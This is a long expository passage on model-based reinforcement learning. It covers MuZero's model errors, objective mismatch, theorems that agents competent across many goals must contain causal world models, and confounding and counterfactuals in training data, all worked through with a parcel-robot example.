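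### How accurate MuZero's model is for other policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how large the error is in practice, which a bound on the error for one policy does not show. They used three deterministic environments in which the agent sees the full state. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, for 100,000 steps; 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander for 1 million steps; and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. They calculated the value error of an action sequence as the absolute difference between its discounted sum of rewards in the real environment and in the learned model.

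The first test used the agent's own behaviour policy, for which the model should be most accurate. The error was close to zero over short rollouts but grew steadily with rollout length, even though no rollout was longer than the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) for which the model was unrolled in training. By this measure, MuZero's models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated their training data.

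He et al. then evaluated every eight-step action sequence in Cart Pole and every four-step sequence in the other two environments, and ranked them by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them. In all three environments, less likely sequences had larger errors. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, perhaps because the policy became more deterministic.

No sensible agent would choose most of those sequences, so the researchers also saved each agent at several points in training and used the model from one point to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy saved at the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies, the ones a planner needs to find. This pattern was weak in Breakout over 5 steps, but when the researchers extended the test to 50 steps, the errors were much larger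 and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced.

He and colleagues tested whether these errors matter for planning. They replaced the value network at the end of each simulated path with random rollouts in the model, so that the value network could not compensate for the model's errors. They compared the learned model with the true one, and ran the search with and without the policy prior, which is the prediction network's estimate of the next move and normally determines where the search looks first.

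| Environment | Learned model, search without the prior | Learned model, search with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works to some degree, far below the true model | better than the prior alone, but the gain is limited |
| Lunar Lander | fails completely | better than the prior alone, but the gain is limited |
| Breakout | fails completely | no better than the prior alone |

They also checked why the prior helps in Cart Pole, and found that search guided by it stayed on paths where the model's value error was smaller. They suggest that MuZero may succeed less because it plans in an accurate model than because training the model gives it richer estimates of values and policies.

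These results date from 2023–24 and concern the original MuZero loss, and He and colleagues caution against extending them to systems with additional losses. The environments showed the full state, so the errors may come from the dynamics network rather than from an encoder that discarded information. The tests also varied only the policy, not the reward or the mechanisms. They therefore show that a reward-trained model can be unreliable for unfamiliar actions, but they do not prove that its representation is insufficient.

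### Later studies of reward-trained models

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states by adding a decoder that turns them back into images. They trained the model on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The images blurred as rollouts lengthened, much more in the Atari games than in the board games. They were also worse for positions from the beginning of training than for recent ones, although the network had once learned from those early positions. The decoder may have caused the poor images, but the errors in predicted values and policies were also generally larger for the early positions.

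In Gomoku, the latent state still gave correct values after it had stopped representing the board correctly. The search sometimes continues past the end of the game or places a stone on an occupied point, and the decoded boards for these impossible positions are blurred. The predicted values still stayed accurate for about 10 steps after the game had been decided.

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength partly to averaging value estimates during search. In Go, some of the model's estimates are too high and others too low, so their mean along a path is much more accurate than a single estimate deep in the search. Longer searches accordingly improved play in Go and Gomoku. They made no difference in Pong, and play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman became worse once the search used thousands of simulations.

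The added decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had earlier reported a similar result, in which a reconstruction loss left MuZero's performance about the same but made its model more faithful to the environment. Two agents can therefore earn nearly the same reward with models of different quality, as in the example of the two parcel encoders.

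Voelcker and colleagues found a further problem with models that draw their predictions at random, and it arises even when the data cover every situation and action. MuZero-style losses compare the value of one outcome sampled from the model with a target from one real outcome. Suppose a heavy parcel under hard braking topples with probability 0.9, and is worth 0 if it topples and 1 if it stays upright. A perfect model samples from the same probabilities, so its outcome differs from the real one with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is also its expected squared error. A model that always predicts toppling is wrong only when the parcel stays upright, so its expected squared error is 0.10. Training would therefore select the wrong model, however many hard stops the data contained.

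Their correction subtracts the variance of the model's own sampled values. For the perfect model this gives 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, below the 0.10 for the model that always predicts toppling. On simulated humanoids, the correction clearly improved the performance of agents trained with a MuZero-style loss, but it mattered less on simulated dogs. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model is deterministic. Value-based training also had a practical limit on the humanoid tasks, where agents achieved only trivial performance unless the researchers added a loss for predicting the next latent state.

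### Objective mismatch

If the model is instead trained to predict observations, with reward left to the planner, better predictions do not always lead to better control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called this problem "objective mismatch" in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, because the model is trained to maximise the likelihood of the next observed state, while the agent's goal is to maximise reward.

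"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares the likelihood that each learned model assigned to data with the reward of a planner that used the model. The comparison includes 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on data from expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend on data that covered the whole state space.

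They then took a Cart Pole model that gave a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. The altered model's planned controls looked much like the original's except at one moment, when a small change in the prediction led to a different action that greatly affected the outcome.

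*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes how an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. A model in which hard braking never topples anything fits the gentle-driving records perfectly, but a planner that relies on it will brake hard whenever this saves time. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a model is fit for planning. A robot that always drives gently can use the same model for years without a failure, so high reward is also weak evidence that the model is accurate.

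*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many proposed remedies for objective mismatch. Value equivalence is one such remedy, which trains the model on what the planner will use. This closes the gap between the model's training objective and the reward, but it ties the model to that reward.

### The case for discarding what reward ignores

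That drawback can be acceptable when capacity is limited. Suppose the latent state has room for one bit. The tape on the parcel is blue or brown with equal probability and is visible in every camera image. A trip lasts 100 steps and includes one hard stop. A model trained to predict the images saves ln 2 = 0.693 nats per step by storing the tape colour, or about 69 nats per trip. Storing the weight saves only the 0.368 nats calculated earlier for the hard stop, so training for likelihood would store the colour. A model trained to predict the reward for upright delivery gains nothing from the colour and would store the weight.

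Grimm and colleagues (2020) prove that maximum-likelihood training can select the wrong model from a restricted family even when the family contains one that is exactly value equivalent to the environment. In their experiments, value-equivalent models could outperform conventional ones with the same capacity limits. MuZero supports the argument on a much larger scale. It slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go, although AlphaZero had been given the rules, and it beat the best earlier model-based method in all 57 Atari games.

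The argument also applies outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network served by drones, where accurately predicting users' coordinates is of little use if the model cannot predict when delays will exceed the service's limits. A model that predicts service quality, energy use and safety risks may be useful without being a full simulator. But the same text cites He and colleagues, who warn that MuZero's model may be excellent for the current policy and less reliable for very different ones.

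He and colleagues found that MuZero's policy prior keeps the search near familiar behaviour, so the model needs to be accurate only there. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero planned as well as a program with a perfect model, even with 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. The model errors that He and colleagues measured therefore need not harm an agent that keeps doing the task it was trained for.

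### When the task or the policy changes

The protection weakens when the familiar behaviour is no longer the best. Suppose the operator opens a shortcut that requires one hard stop. The reward is 2 for each parcel that arrives upright by the shortcut and still 1 for each parcel sent by the ordinary route. On the shortcut, the expected reward is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for a light parcel and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for a heavy one. A robot that remembers the label sends light parcels by the shortcut and heavy ones by the ordinary route, earning 1.4 per parcel on average. A robot that has discarded the label can't separate them, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 2 = 1 on the shortcut, the same as on the ordinary route. The two robots performed equally well before the shortcut opened, but the second now earns 0.4 less per parcel on average.

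The policy prior would make it harder even to discover the shortcut. In the formula that He and colleagues give, MuZero's search scores each action a as

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n_a),

where Q(a) is the average value found so far, P(a) the prior probability, N the number of simulations so far and n_a the number that tried a. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises slowly. Suppose the prior gives hard braking a probability of 0.01 after long training on gentle driving, the search starts untried actions at a value of 0, and gentle driving has a value of 1. The search then first tries hard braking after about 4,800 simulations. MuZero used 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games. During training it adds random noise to the prior, which makes it try unlikely actions sooner, but an agent in use may run without the noise. The prior that keeps the search away from the model's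 errors also keeps it away from the action that the new task rewards.

Training a model too narrowly can hurt performance even within one task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near the best trajectory, which helped Cart Pole agents that had little data. But when the training points lay too close to that trajectory, performance declined because the planner's small random deviations took it to states the model had not learned.

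Retraining the robot for a new task is harder without a simulator. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally owned their simulators and could easily generate whatever variation they wanted. A reward-specific model makes sense in that setting, because a new task only requires another round of training. The warehouse operator has no simulator, so the robot would have to topple real parcels to learn the effect of hard braking. Retraining would also have to change both the encoder and the dynamics model.

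Leaving out information does even more harm when a mechanism changes, because the same reward can then depend on facts that never used to affect it. On the dry floor, a robot rewarded for placing boxes accurately did not need to encode whether they were cardboard or plastic, but after the pipe bursts its reward depends on the material. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) likewise treats a model fitted closely to the current policy's data as tolerable for a single task, but treats correcting the mismatch as critical when the environment changes.

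If the operator had mixed shortcut deliveries with ordinary ones from the start, the robot would have earned 0.4 less reward without the weight in its representation on every parcel for which the shortcut was open. Training for reward would then have favoured an encoder that kept the weight.

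## When competence across many goals and conditions does require it

The shortcut makes a parcel's weight worth remembering because the best action there depends on it. Each further task, or change in the warehouse, can make more information worth remembering. Several theorems address whether an agent that does well across enough goals or conditions must contain a model that predicts the results of interventions in general.

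These theorems descend from the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which proves much less than its usual summary, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must choose its actions deterministically. The "model" is then just a list of which action goes with which state, and every state may have the same action. For example, a robot that keeps every parcel upright by always driving gently has the same action listed for light and heavy parcels. The newer theorems avoid this problem because they require competence in so many situations that no constant policy can achieve it.

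### Coping with changed mechanisms

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the task fixed and change the environment. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and, for each variable, a rule that gives the probability of its values from its direct causes. Anyone with the network can predict the result of an intervention by replacing one variable's rule and keeping the others. The agent makes a single decision and receives a utility that depends on that decision and some of the variables.

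Each domain results from a local intervention, which changes a variable's value without reference to any other variable, for example by fixing it, shifting it by a constant or swapping yes and no. A domain may also mix several such interventions in set proportions. The agent knows which mixture applies but gets no practice in the new domain.

The theorem assumes that the decision does not influence anything else that the utility depends on, so it covers forecasting and classification but not driving. The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best for every distribution of the variables, since an agent with such a policy would not need to adapt. Under these assumptions, the optimal policies for all mixtures of local interventions determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility, both its arrows and its probabilities, including variables that the agent never observes. The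 result holds for almost all networks, except in cases of exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of a payoff without changing its average.

An insurance problem shows how choices can reveal so much. On the wet floor from the earlier example, plastic boxes skid past their marks with probability 0.7 and cardboard ones with probability 0.1. A program decides whether to insure each box without seeing it. An uninsured box earns 1 if it stops on its mark and 0 if it skids, while an insured box earns 0.6 either way. Insuring a box doesn't affect whether it skids, so the decision is of the permitted kind.

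An experimenter now sends only plastic boxes, lets a share q of them slide freely and clamps the rest to their marks. The program is given q but not which boxes are clamped. An uninsured box earns 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q on average, so the best policy is to insure when q exceeds 0.4/0.7 = 0.571. An experimenter who knows the payoffs but not the physics can observe the value of q at which the program starts insuring and calculate the probability that a plastic box skids, 0.4/0.571 = 0.7.

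Cardboard boxes rarely skid, so here the experimenter lets a share q slide freely and pushes the rest past their marks. An uninsured box earns 0.9q, and the program stops insuring once q exceeds 0.667. Since 0.6/0.667 = 0.9, a cardboard box stops on its mark with probability 0.9. Changing the material changed the chance of skidding, so material is a cause of skidding. If the experimenter repeats the test with the usual supply of boxes and the program switches at q = 0.8, boxes in general stop on their marks with probability 0.75, so a quarter of them are plastic. The program's choices reveal all this even though the program never observed a box. The general proof repeats the calculation, starting with the direct causes of the utility and working back through their causes.

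The estimate is less exact when the program is imperfect. A program with an expected loss of up to 0.04 may switch anywhere between q = 0.514 and q = 0.629 in the test with plastic boxes, which puts the experimenter's estimate between 0.64 and 0.78. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small losses, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the loss. The recovered graph can miss causal links whose effects are smaller than these errors.

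A simulation tested the procedure on 1,000 random environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and compared the recovered graphs and probabilities with random guesses at different levels of regret. The results show that causal structure can be recovered from choices in very small environments when the experimenter can create any domain at will, but not that a trained network would have the competence the procedure relies on.

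A companion theorem establishes the converse, that anyone who has the causal network can calculate the best policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the network's variables. Suppose a rubber mat steadies heavy parcels but not light ones. Adding the mat is not a local intervention, because its effect depends on weight. An agent that copes with all the local interventions still has enough information to cope with the mat, provided someone tells it the new rule. Competence across simple changes therefore implies the knowledge needed for more complicated changes that were never tested.

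The price is a very strong premise, since the agent must do well under local interventions on every variable, including those it cannot see. Richens and Everitt expect agents that withstand fewer changes to have learned some causal facts, though not the whole network. They also expect the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended it to sequential decisions of that kind, according to Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*

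### Reaching many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and change the goal. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so it must be able to right a toppled parcel, for example. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the aisle with a heavy parcel, brake hard, then see the parcel topple", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

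The agent chooses actions deterministically from the goal and the history. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. With δ = 0.5, it may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, which could itself fail most of the time on a hard goal.

The theorem states that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

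|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is √(0.5/100) = 0.071 with no failures and √(0.5/50) = 0.10 at a failure rate of 0.5. Greater depth can make up for more frequent failure. The bound is also 0.071 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 1,001.

The proof extracts these probabilities with either-or goals. Suppose a manoeuvre topples a certain parcel with unknown probability P. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

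- steer left first, then perform the manoeuvre 50 times and see the parcel topple at most k times;
- steer right first, then perform the manoeuvre 50 times and see it topple more than k times.

The robot can always set the parcel up again, so its chance of success depends only on the number of topplings, X, which follows a binomial distribution. The opening turn commits it to one side. A perfect agent turns right while k is small and switches to left once "at most k" is the more likely outcome. The switch occurs at the median number of topplings, which is within one of 50P. If the agent switches at k = 25, the experimenter estimates P as 25/50 = 0.5. Each trial uses two sub-goals, one for the setting and action and one for the outcome, and the opening turn adds another, so 50 trials need a depth of 101.

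An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong k, but the bound on its failure rate limits how far off it can be. If it chooses "at most k", that outcome must be at least (1 − δ) times as probable as "more than k". At the switching point k*, it follows that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). With N trials, k* must then be within √[NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)] of NP, by a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. Dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's bound.

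The bound is loose. For P = 0.5 and 50 trials, calculating with exact binomial probabilities shows that a perfect agent switches at 25 and an agent with δ = 0.5 can switch only between 23 and 27, an error of at most 0.04.

Rare outcomes are a weak point. If the manoeuvre topples the parcel with probability 0.01, the chance of no topplings in 50 trials is 0.99^50 = 0.605. A perfect agent therefore chooses "at most k" even for k = 0, as it would if the parcel could never topple. Richens and colleagues accept this consequence. Agents that fail sometimes, or pursue only goals of limited depth, need a model of the more common transitions but may leave out unlikely ones, including an accident that an operator may care about most.

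An agent's choices on myopic goals, which it must reach with its next action, show nothing about the value of any single transition probability. The agent needs to know only which action makes the desired outcome most likely. If a robot chooses gentle driving over hard braking to keep a parcel upright, this shows that hard braking is no less likely to topple the parcel, but the probability of toppling could be 0.01 for both actions or 0.99 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that any set of optimal myopic choices is compatible with an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so each transition probability can take any value from 0 to 1. With 50 trials, by contrast, the experimenter can use the threshold k to measure the probability.

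### The 20-state experiment

Real agents do not meet a failure bound on every goal. To test whether the extraction still works, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random actions, using ten agents for each record length.

They used a simpler procedure than the one in the proof, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures. Suppose an outcome has probability P = 0.9. Fifty successes in a row have probability 0.0052, which is between the probabilities of two failures in a row (0.01) and three (0.001). A perfect agent therefore chooses two failures over fifty successes, but fifty successes over three failures. Using the midpoint, 2.5, and solving P^50 = (1 − P)^2.5 gives an estimate of 0.894 for P.

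The table shows the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

| Length of training record | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 5,000 steps | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, at every depth, so the theorem guarantees nothing for them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error when the agents did well on average. Deeper goals hardly improved the recovery for agents trained on 500 steps, presumably because those agents had poor models to recover.

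That explanation is natural because the agents were model-based. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its record and planned with them, and the procedure reconstructed those estimates from its choices. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction tolerates imperfect agents, but only the theorem supports the claim that an agent trained without an explicit model would develop one.

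### What many goals leave undetermined

In a fully observed environment, the transition probabilities determine the outcome of every action sequence and every policy. An agent that can reach a limited set of either-or goals therefore has the information to predict the outcomes of action sequences that were not part of any of those goals. The theorem requires only about n such goals for each transition, not all goals of depth n.

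This result does not cover changed mechanisms, because it assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same. Richens and colleagues also show that reaching any goal in one environment requires strictly less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in it. Suppose a robot's environment has states that record whether the floor is wet and whether a warning lamp is on, and the two always change together. The robot can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is after each action, even if it doesn't know whether the wet floor switches on the lamp or a fault in the lamp's circuit sets off the sprinklers. To also cope with an electrician disconnecting the lamp, it must know which of these is true.

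### Average competence and hidden states

Nayebi argues that these assumptions are too strong, because no practical test could establish a bound that holds for every goal, and many current learning algorithms use policies that choose randomly between actions. Nayebi's theorem allows random choices and requires only low average regret over the either-or goals.

The proof treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. If the likelier outcome has probability 0.5 + m and the agent bets on the other one with probability w, its regret as a share of the best achievable success is

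δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

For an outcome with probability 0.9, m is 0.4 and betting wrongly every time gives a regret of 0.89. For an outcome with probability 0.51, the regret is only 0.04. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about lopsided bets, but allows many mistakes about nearly even ones. With N trials, only thresholds near the expected number of successes give nearly even bets. An experimenter can therefore recover the transition probability approximately, despite these mistakes, by adding up how often the agent chooses "more than k" across all values of k.

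If the average regret is δ̄, the average error in one version of the bound is at most 1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. More trials reduce every term except 1.5δ̄, whereas the bound of Richens and colleagues goes to zero as goals get deeper, at any fixed failure rate below 1. The bounds differ because a low average can hide complete failure on some transitions. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 could fail every bet about 100 of them, and those might be the ones that involve hard braking.

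The theorem recovers the interventional kernel if choosing an action in the environment is equivalent to setting it from outside. Any departure from that condition adds to the error. Even exact recovery of the kernel does not determine counterfactuals.

The original extraction procedure fails when states are hidden. If the robot can no longer see the label, its observations halfway down the aisle fit both a light and a heavy parcel, so the chance of winning a bet about toppling is a weighted average of two transition probabilities. Different underlying dynamics can then produce the same choices, and an experimenter who sees only those choices can't tell the dynamics apart. Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent must learn in this situation. Nayebi uses tests of observable events instead of transition probabilities, and concludes that an agent with low average regret on bets about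 these tests must have a memory that separates histories with clearly different predictions.

For example, a tester asks the parcel robot, halfway down the aisle, to bet on whether its parcel would topple if it braked hard. The robot reports its bet without affecting the parcel. A bet on toppling wins with probability 0.9 for a heavy parcel and 0.1 for a light one. A robot whose memory no longer distinguishes the two must bet on toppling with the same probability b in both cases. By the formula above, its regret is 0.89(1 − b) with heavy parcels and 0.89b with light ones. Over equal numbers of each, its average regret is 0.44 for any b, so a robot with lower average regret must have kept some information about the label.

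This is directly relevant to the encoder that forgets the label after pickup. But the penalty for forgetting shrinks as such bets become rarer, and disappears if nobody ever asks about hard braking.

When agents need a distinction to do well on the tests, different agents should make the same one. Nayebi shows that if two agents keep no more distinctions than they need and their regret approaches zero, they must divide histories into the same groups wherever decisions depend on them. They may still encode those groups differently.

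### When nobody announces the domain

Richens and Everitt assume in their theorem that the agent knows which change has occurred. They argue that a known change is easier to handle than an unknown one, so whatever an agent must know in the easier case, it must also know in the harder one. But a robot that enters a loading bay after a pipe has burst may not be told, and must then work out the state of the floor from its own experience.

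Yamin and colleagues study this case with an agent that sees the current state and its own past but not the domain, which stays fixed throughout an episode. The agent compresses its history into a memory, and its actions depend only on that memory and the goal. The researchers ask when the memory must differ between two domains.

The theorem requires a state that any near-optimal policy reaches with at least some minimum probability in both domains, and at which every good action in one domain is bad in the other. Different physics alone is not enough. If a moderate push brings a box to its mark on both wet and dry floors, the robot can use it without knowing which floor it is on. Suppose instead that the robot reaches the bay with a box and must push gently if the floor is wet and hard if it is dry. If its memory had the same distribution in both cases, it would push gently equally often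 in both and lose reward in at least one.

The theorem turns this argument into a bound. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the bay, g the discount on reward by that time, Δ the loss from choosing a wrong push and ε the robot's total shortfall from the best policy. The probability of a wrong push at the bay is at most η = ε/(ρgΔ). Write η_wet and η_dry for the values of η on the two floors. The distributions of the robot's memory on the two floors must then differ by at least 1 − η_wet − η_dry, where the difference is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any single event. If the robot always reaches the bay (ρ = 1), g = 0.9, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.045, then η is 0.1 on each floor and the memory distributions must differ by at least 0.8.

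This requires the robot to have some evidence about the floor before it pushes, perhaps because its wheels slipped on the way. If both floors looked and felt the same until the push, no robot could do well on both, so the theorem would not apply.

The memory may still hold as little as a single bit for "push gently" or "push hard", which would satisfy the theorem but could not be used to predict how far a plastic box would skid. Yamin and colleagues therefore add probe goals, whose value for each action is the expected result of some measurement on the next state. They prove that if the memory contains enough to predict these values for every action, an approximate interventional kernel can be decoded from it. For instance, if a probe's value is the probability of skidding and the memory gives it to within 0.05, that probability can differ by at most 0.1 between two histories that share a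 memory.

Good performance implies that memories must differ, but the decoding result assumes much of what it concludes, because a memory that gives the value of every probe for every action already contains the expected results of those actions. The result does add a list of what must be decodable from a memory before it counts as a local model. Alongside the two theorems, the paper also includes a demonstration in a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells through which an agent moves.

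### From a competent agent to its representation

The four results differ in where they locate the information.

| Result | What varies | Competence assumed | Where the information must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | the environment, with each change announced | low regret in every domain | the policies for all domains together |
| Richens and colleagues | the goal | a limited failure rate on every goal | the policy for all goals together |
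| Nayebi | bets about transitions or future observations | low regret on average | the policy, or the memory when states are hidden |
| Yamin and colleagues | the goal and an unannounced domain | low regret for every goal and domain | the memory at the point where actions must differ |

An either-or goal specifies a situation, such as hard braking with a heavy parcel. The parcel robot can choose the right option because it knows how heavy parcels behave in general, without remembering whether the parcel on its tray is heavy. In a fully observed environment, the sensors supply that fact whenever the robot needs it. The goal theorem therefore shows that the robot has learned the right dynamics, but only the memory results show that its latent state keeps the right facts.

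A sceptic might also doubt that the policy contains a model in any interesting sense, because a huge lookup table listing the right first action for every either-or goal would pass the extraction procedure. An experimenter could compute the transition probabilities from the table, although nothing in it would simulate a parcel. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy and the model carry the same information, and they say explicitly that the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. They add that a network computes its policy from its internal activations, so the activations must contain the information too. This shows that the information is present, but not that a dynamics model could use it in a rollout. A network too small to store the table would have to compute its answers more compactly. Simulation is a plausible way to do that, but none of the theorems proves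 that the network would use it.

Richens and colleagues measure competence by success in the real environment, so the probabilities they recover are approximately the true ones. If they assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. Older representation theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it held certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be false.

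They conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because any agent that reaches a wide range of long-term goals must have learned a model. The theorem supports this for agents that meet its definition of competence. It does not show that designers must build the model explicitly, since model-free training might produce one as a by-product. It also does not cover an agent that does many useful jobs but fails at goals that require counting topplings. Such an agent may have a partial model, or it may have a good one that it uses badly, in which case the extraction procedure may miss knowledge that examining the network's activations directly would find.

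All four results assume an agent that is already competent, and none shows that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but that it cannot learn one that its training data do not determine. For example, unlimited observations of two variables can determine exactly how often their values occur together without determining which one causes the other. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee good decisions after an intervention on either variable without further data or assumptions.

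The theorems also limit what training can achieve. If a method could use the gentle-driving records alone to produce a robot with guaranteed low regret on bets about hard braking, an experimenter could use the robot's choices to work out a probability that the records do not contain. No such method can exist, so the robot's designers must supply the missing facts or let it learn them by braking hard.

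## What the training data must contain

Records that include hard braking can still mislead a modeller for three reasons. The records may lack the action or situation in question (coverage). Whoever chose the action may have known something that also affected its outcome (confounding). Each parcel makes a trip only once, so no record shows what would have happened to the same parcel under a different action (coupling). Confounding and gaps in coverage lead to wrong predictions about interventions, while coupling matters only for counterfactuals.

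### Missing actions and well-informed operators

The gentle-driving records do not cover hard braking. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives a minimal example of this problem. A demonstrator always takes action 0 and the outcome is always 0, so the records are the same whether action 1 would lead to outcome 0 or outcome 1.

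Confounding can arise even when the records contain plenty of hard braking. Suppose human operators drive the parcel robot, read each label, and brake hard only with light parcels. The toppling rate under hard braking in their logs is 0.1. If they had braked at random, half of the parcels would have been heavy and the rate would have been 0.5. Logging more trips only keeps the estimate closer to 0.1, and a planner that relies on it will brake hard with heavy parcels too.

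If the logs include the label, the modeller can remove the confounding by looking at light and heavy parcels separately. But these operators never braked hard with a heavy parcel, so the logs still don't cover that case. Logs from less careful operators would. Suppose they brake hard with 90% of light parcels and 10% of heavy ones. A tenth of the hard stops then involve a heavy parcel, and the raw toppling rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. To correct this, the modeller calculates the rate for each weight and averages over all parcels, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Statisticians call this a backdoor adjustment.

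An encoder can undo the correction by dropping the label after pickup. The dynamics model then receives only z and the action, and it learns the rate of 0.18. The earlier prediction of 0.5 was right on average, but 0.18 is too low, and underestimating the rate is the dangerous direction of error.

The better the operators are at avoiding accidents, the less an encoder can learn from their logs about what causes accidents, and the less training favours keeping the label. With random braking, the label lowers the expected log loss by 0.368 nats per hard stop. On the logs of the less careful operators, it lowers the loss by 0.146 nats, from 0.471 to 0.325. On the logs of the perfectly careful operators, it doesn't lower the loss at all, because every hard stop has a toppling rate of 0.1 and the label doesn't improve the prediction.

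### One outcome per case

Random braking with every kind of parcel removes both problems, but each parcel still yields only one outcome. The two warehouses with matching toppling rates illustrated the resulting ambiguity, and *WhatIf* gives a simpler example. Let U be a standard normal variable. The outcomes under actions a and a′ are (U, U) in one model and (U, −U) in the other. Since −U has the same distribution as U, the two models agree on the distribution of outcomes under each action, so no experiment that tries one action per case can distinguish them.

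Suppose someone takes action a and observes 1.3. The outcome under a′ would have been 1.3 in the (U, U) model and −1.3 in the (U, −U) model. If higher outcomes are better, switching from a to a′ never does harm in the first model but does harm in half of all cases in the second, although its average effect is zero in both.

Seeing the outcome U does not lower the expected squared error that a forecaster can guarantee across both models. If the forecaster sees U and guesses c, the squared error is (c − U)² in one model and (c + U)² in the other, and the mean of the two is c² + U². The expected squared error is therefore at least 1 in at least one of the models. The forecaster could achieve 1 in both by ignoring U and always guessing 0.

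A more powerful generative model does not determine what would have happened under another action. Such a model turns random noise into outcomes, so one way to estimate a counterfactual is to infer the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it under the other action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that the noise can be relabelled separately for each action without changing how well the model fits the records. In the paper's example, a model may decode the noise N under a′ as either N or −N. Both versions fit the records perfectly but give opposite counterfactuals.

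These examples are instances of the causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved for structural causal models. Such a model gives a rule for computing each variable from its causes and from chance events. Two levels of Pearl's hierarchy collapse in a model if the complete set of answers at the lower level determines every answer at the higher one. The theorem states that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero among all structural causal models. If a model is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 its associations do not determine the answer to some interventional question, and its interventional probabilities do not determine the answer to some counterfactual question.

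The theorem applies to someone who has the distributions but knows nothing more about how they arose, and even then the data can settle some questions. A modeller who also knows that the robot braked at random can interpret the association between braking and what followed as the effect of braking.

### When conditioning equals intervening

Write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow if someone set the action to a. Yu lists three conditions under which a model trained on records learns the effect of setting an action:

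- Consistency: whenever the recorded action is a, the recorded outcome is Y(a).
- Conditional exchangeability: given the history h, the action taken carries no further information about Y(a).
- Positivity: after every history in question, the policy takes every action in question with positive probability.

The derivation takes one line:

P(Y = y | h, do(a)) = P(Y(a) = y | h) = P(Y(a) = y | h, a) = P(Y = y | h, a).

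The first equality is the definition of Y(a), the second uses exchangeability and the third uses consistency. Positivity ensures that the records contain cases from which to estimate the last term.

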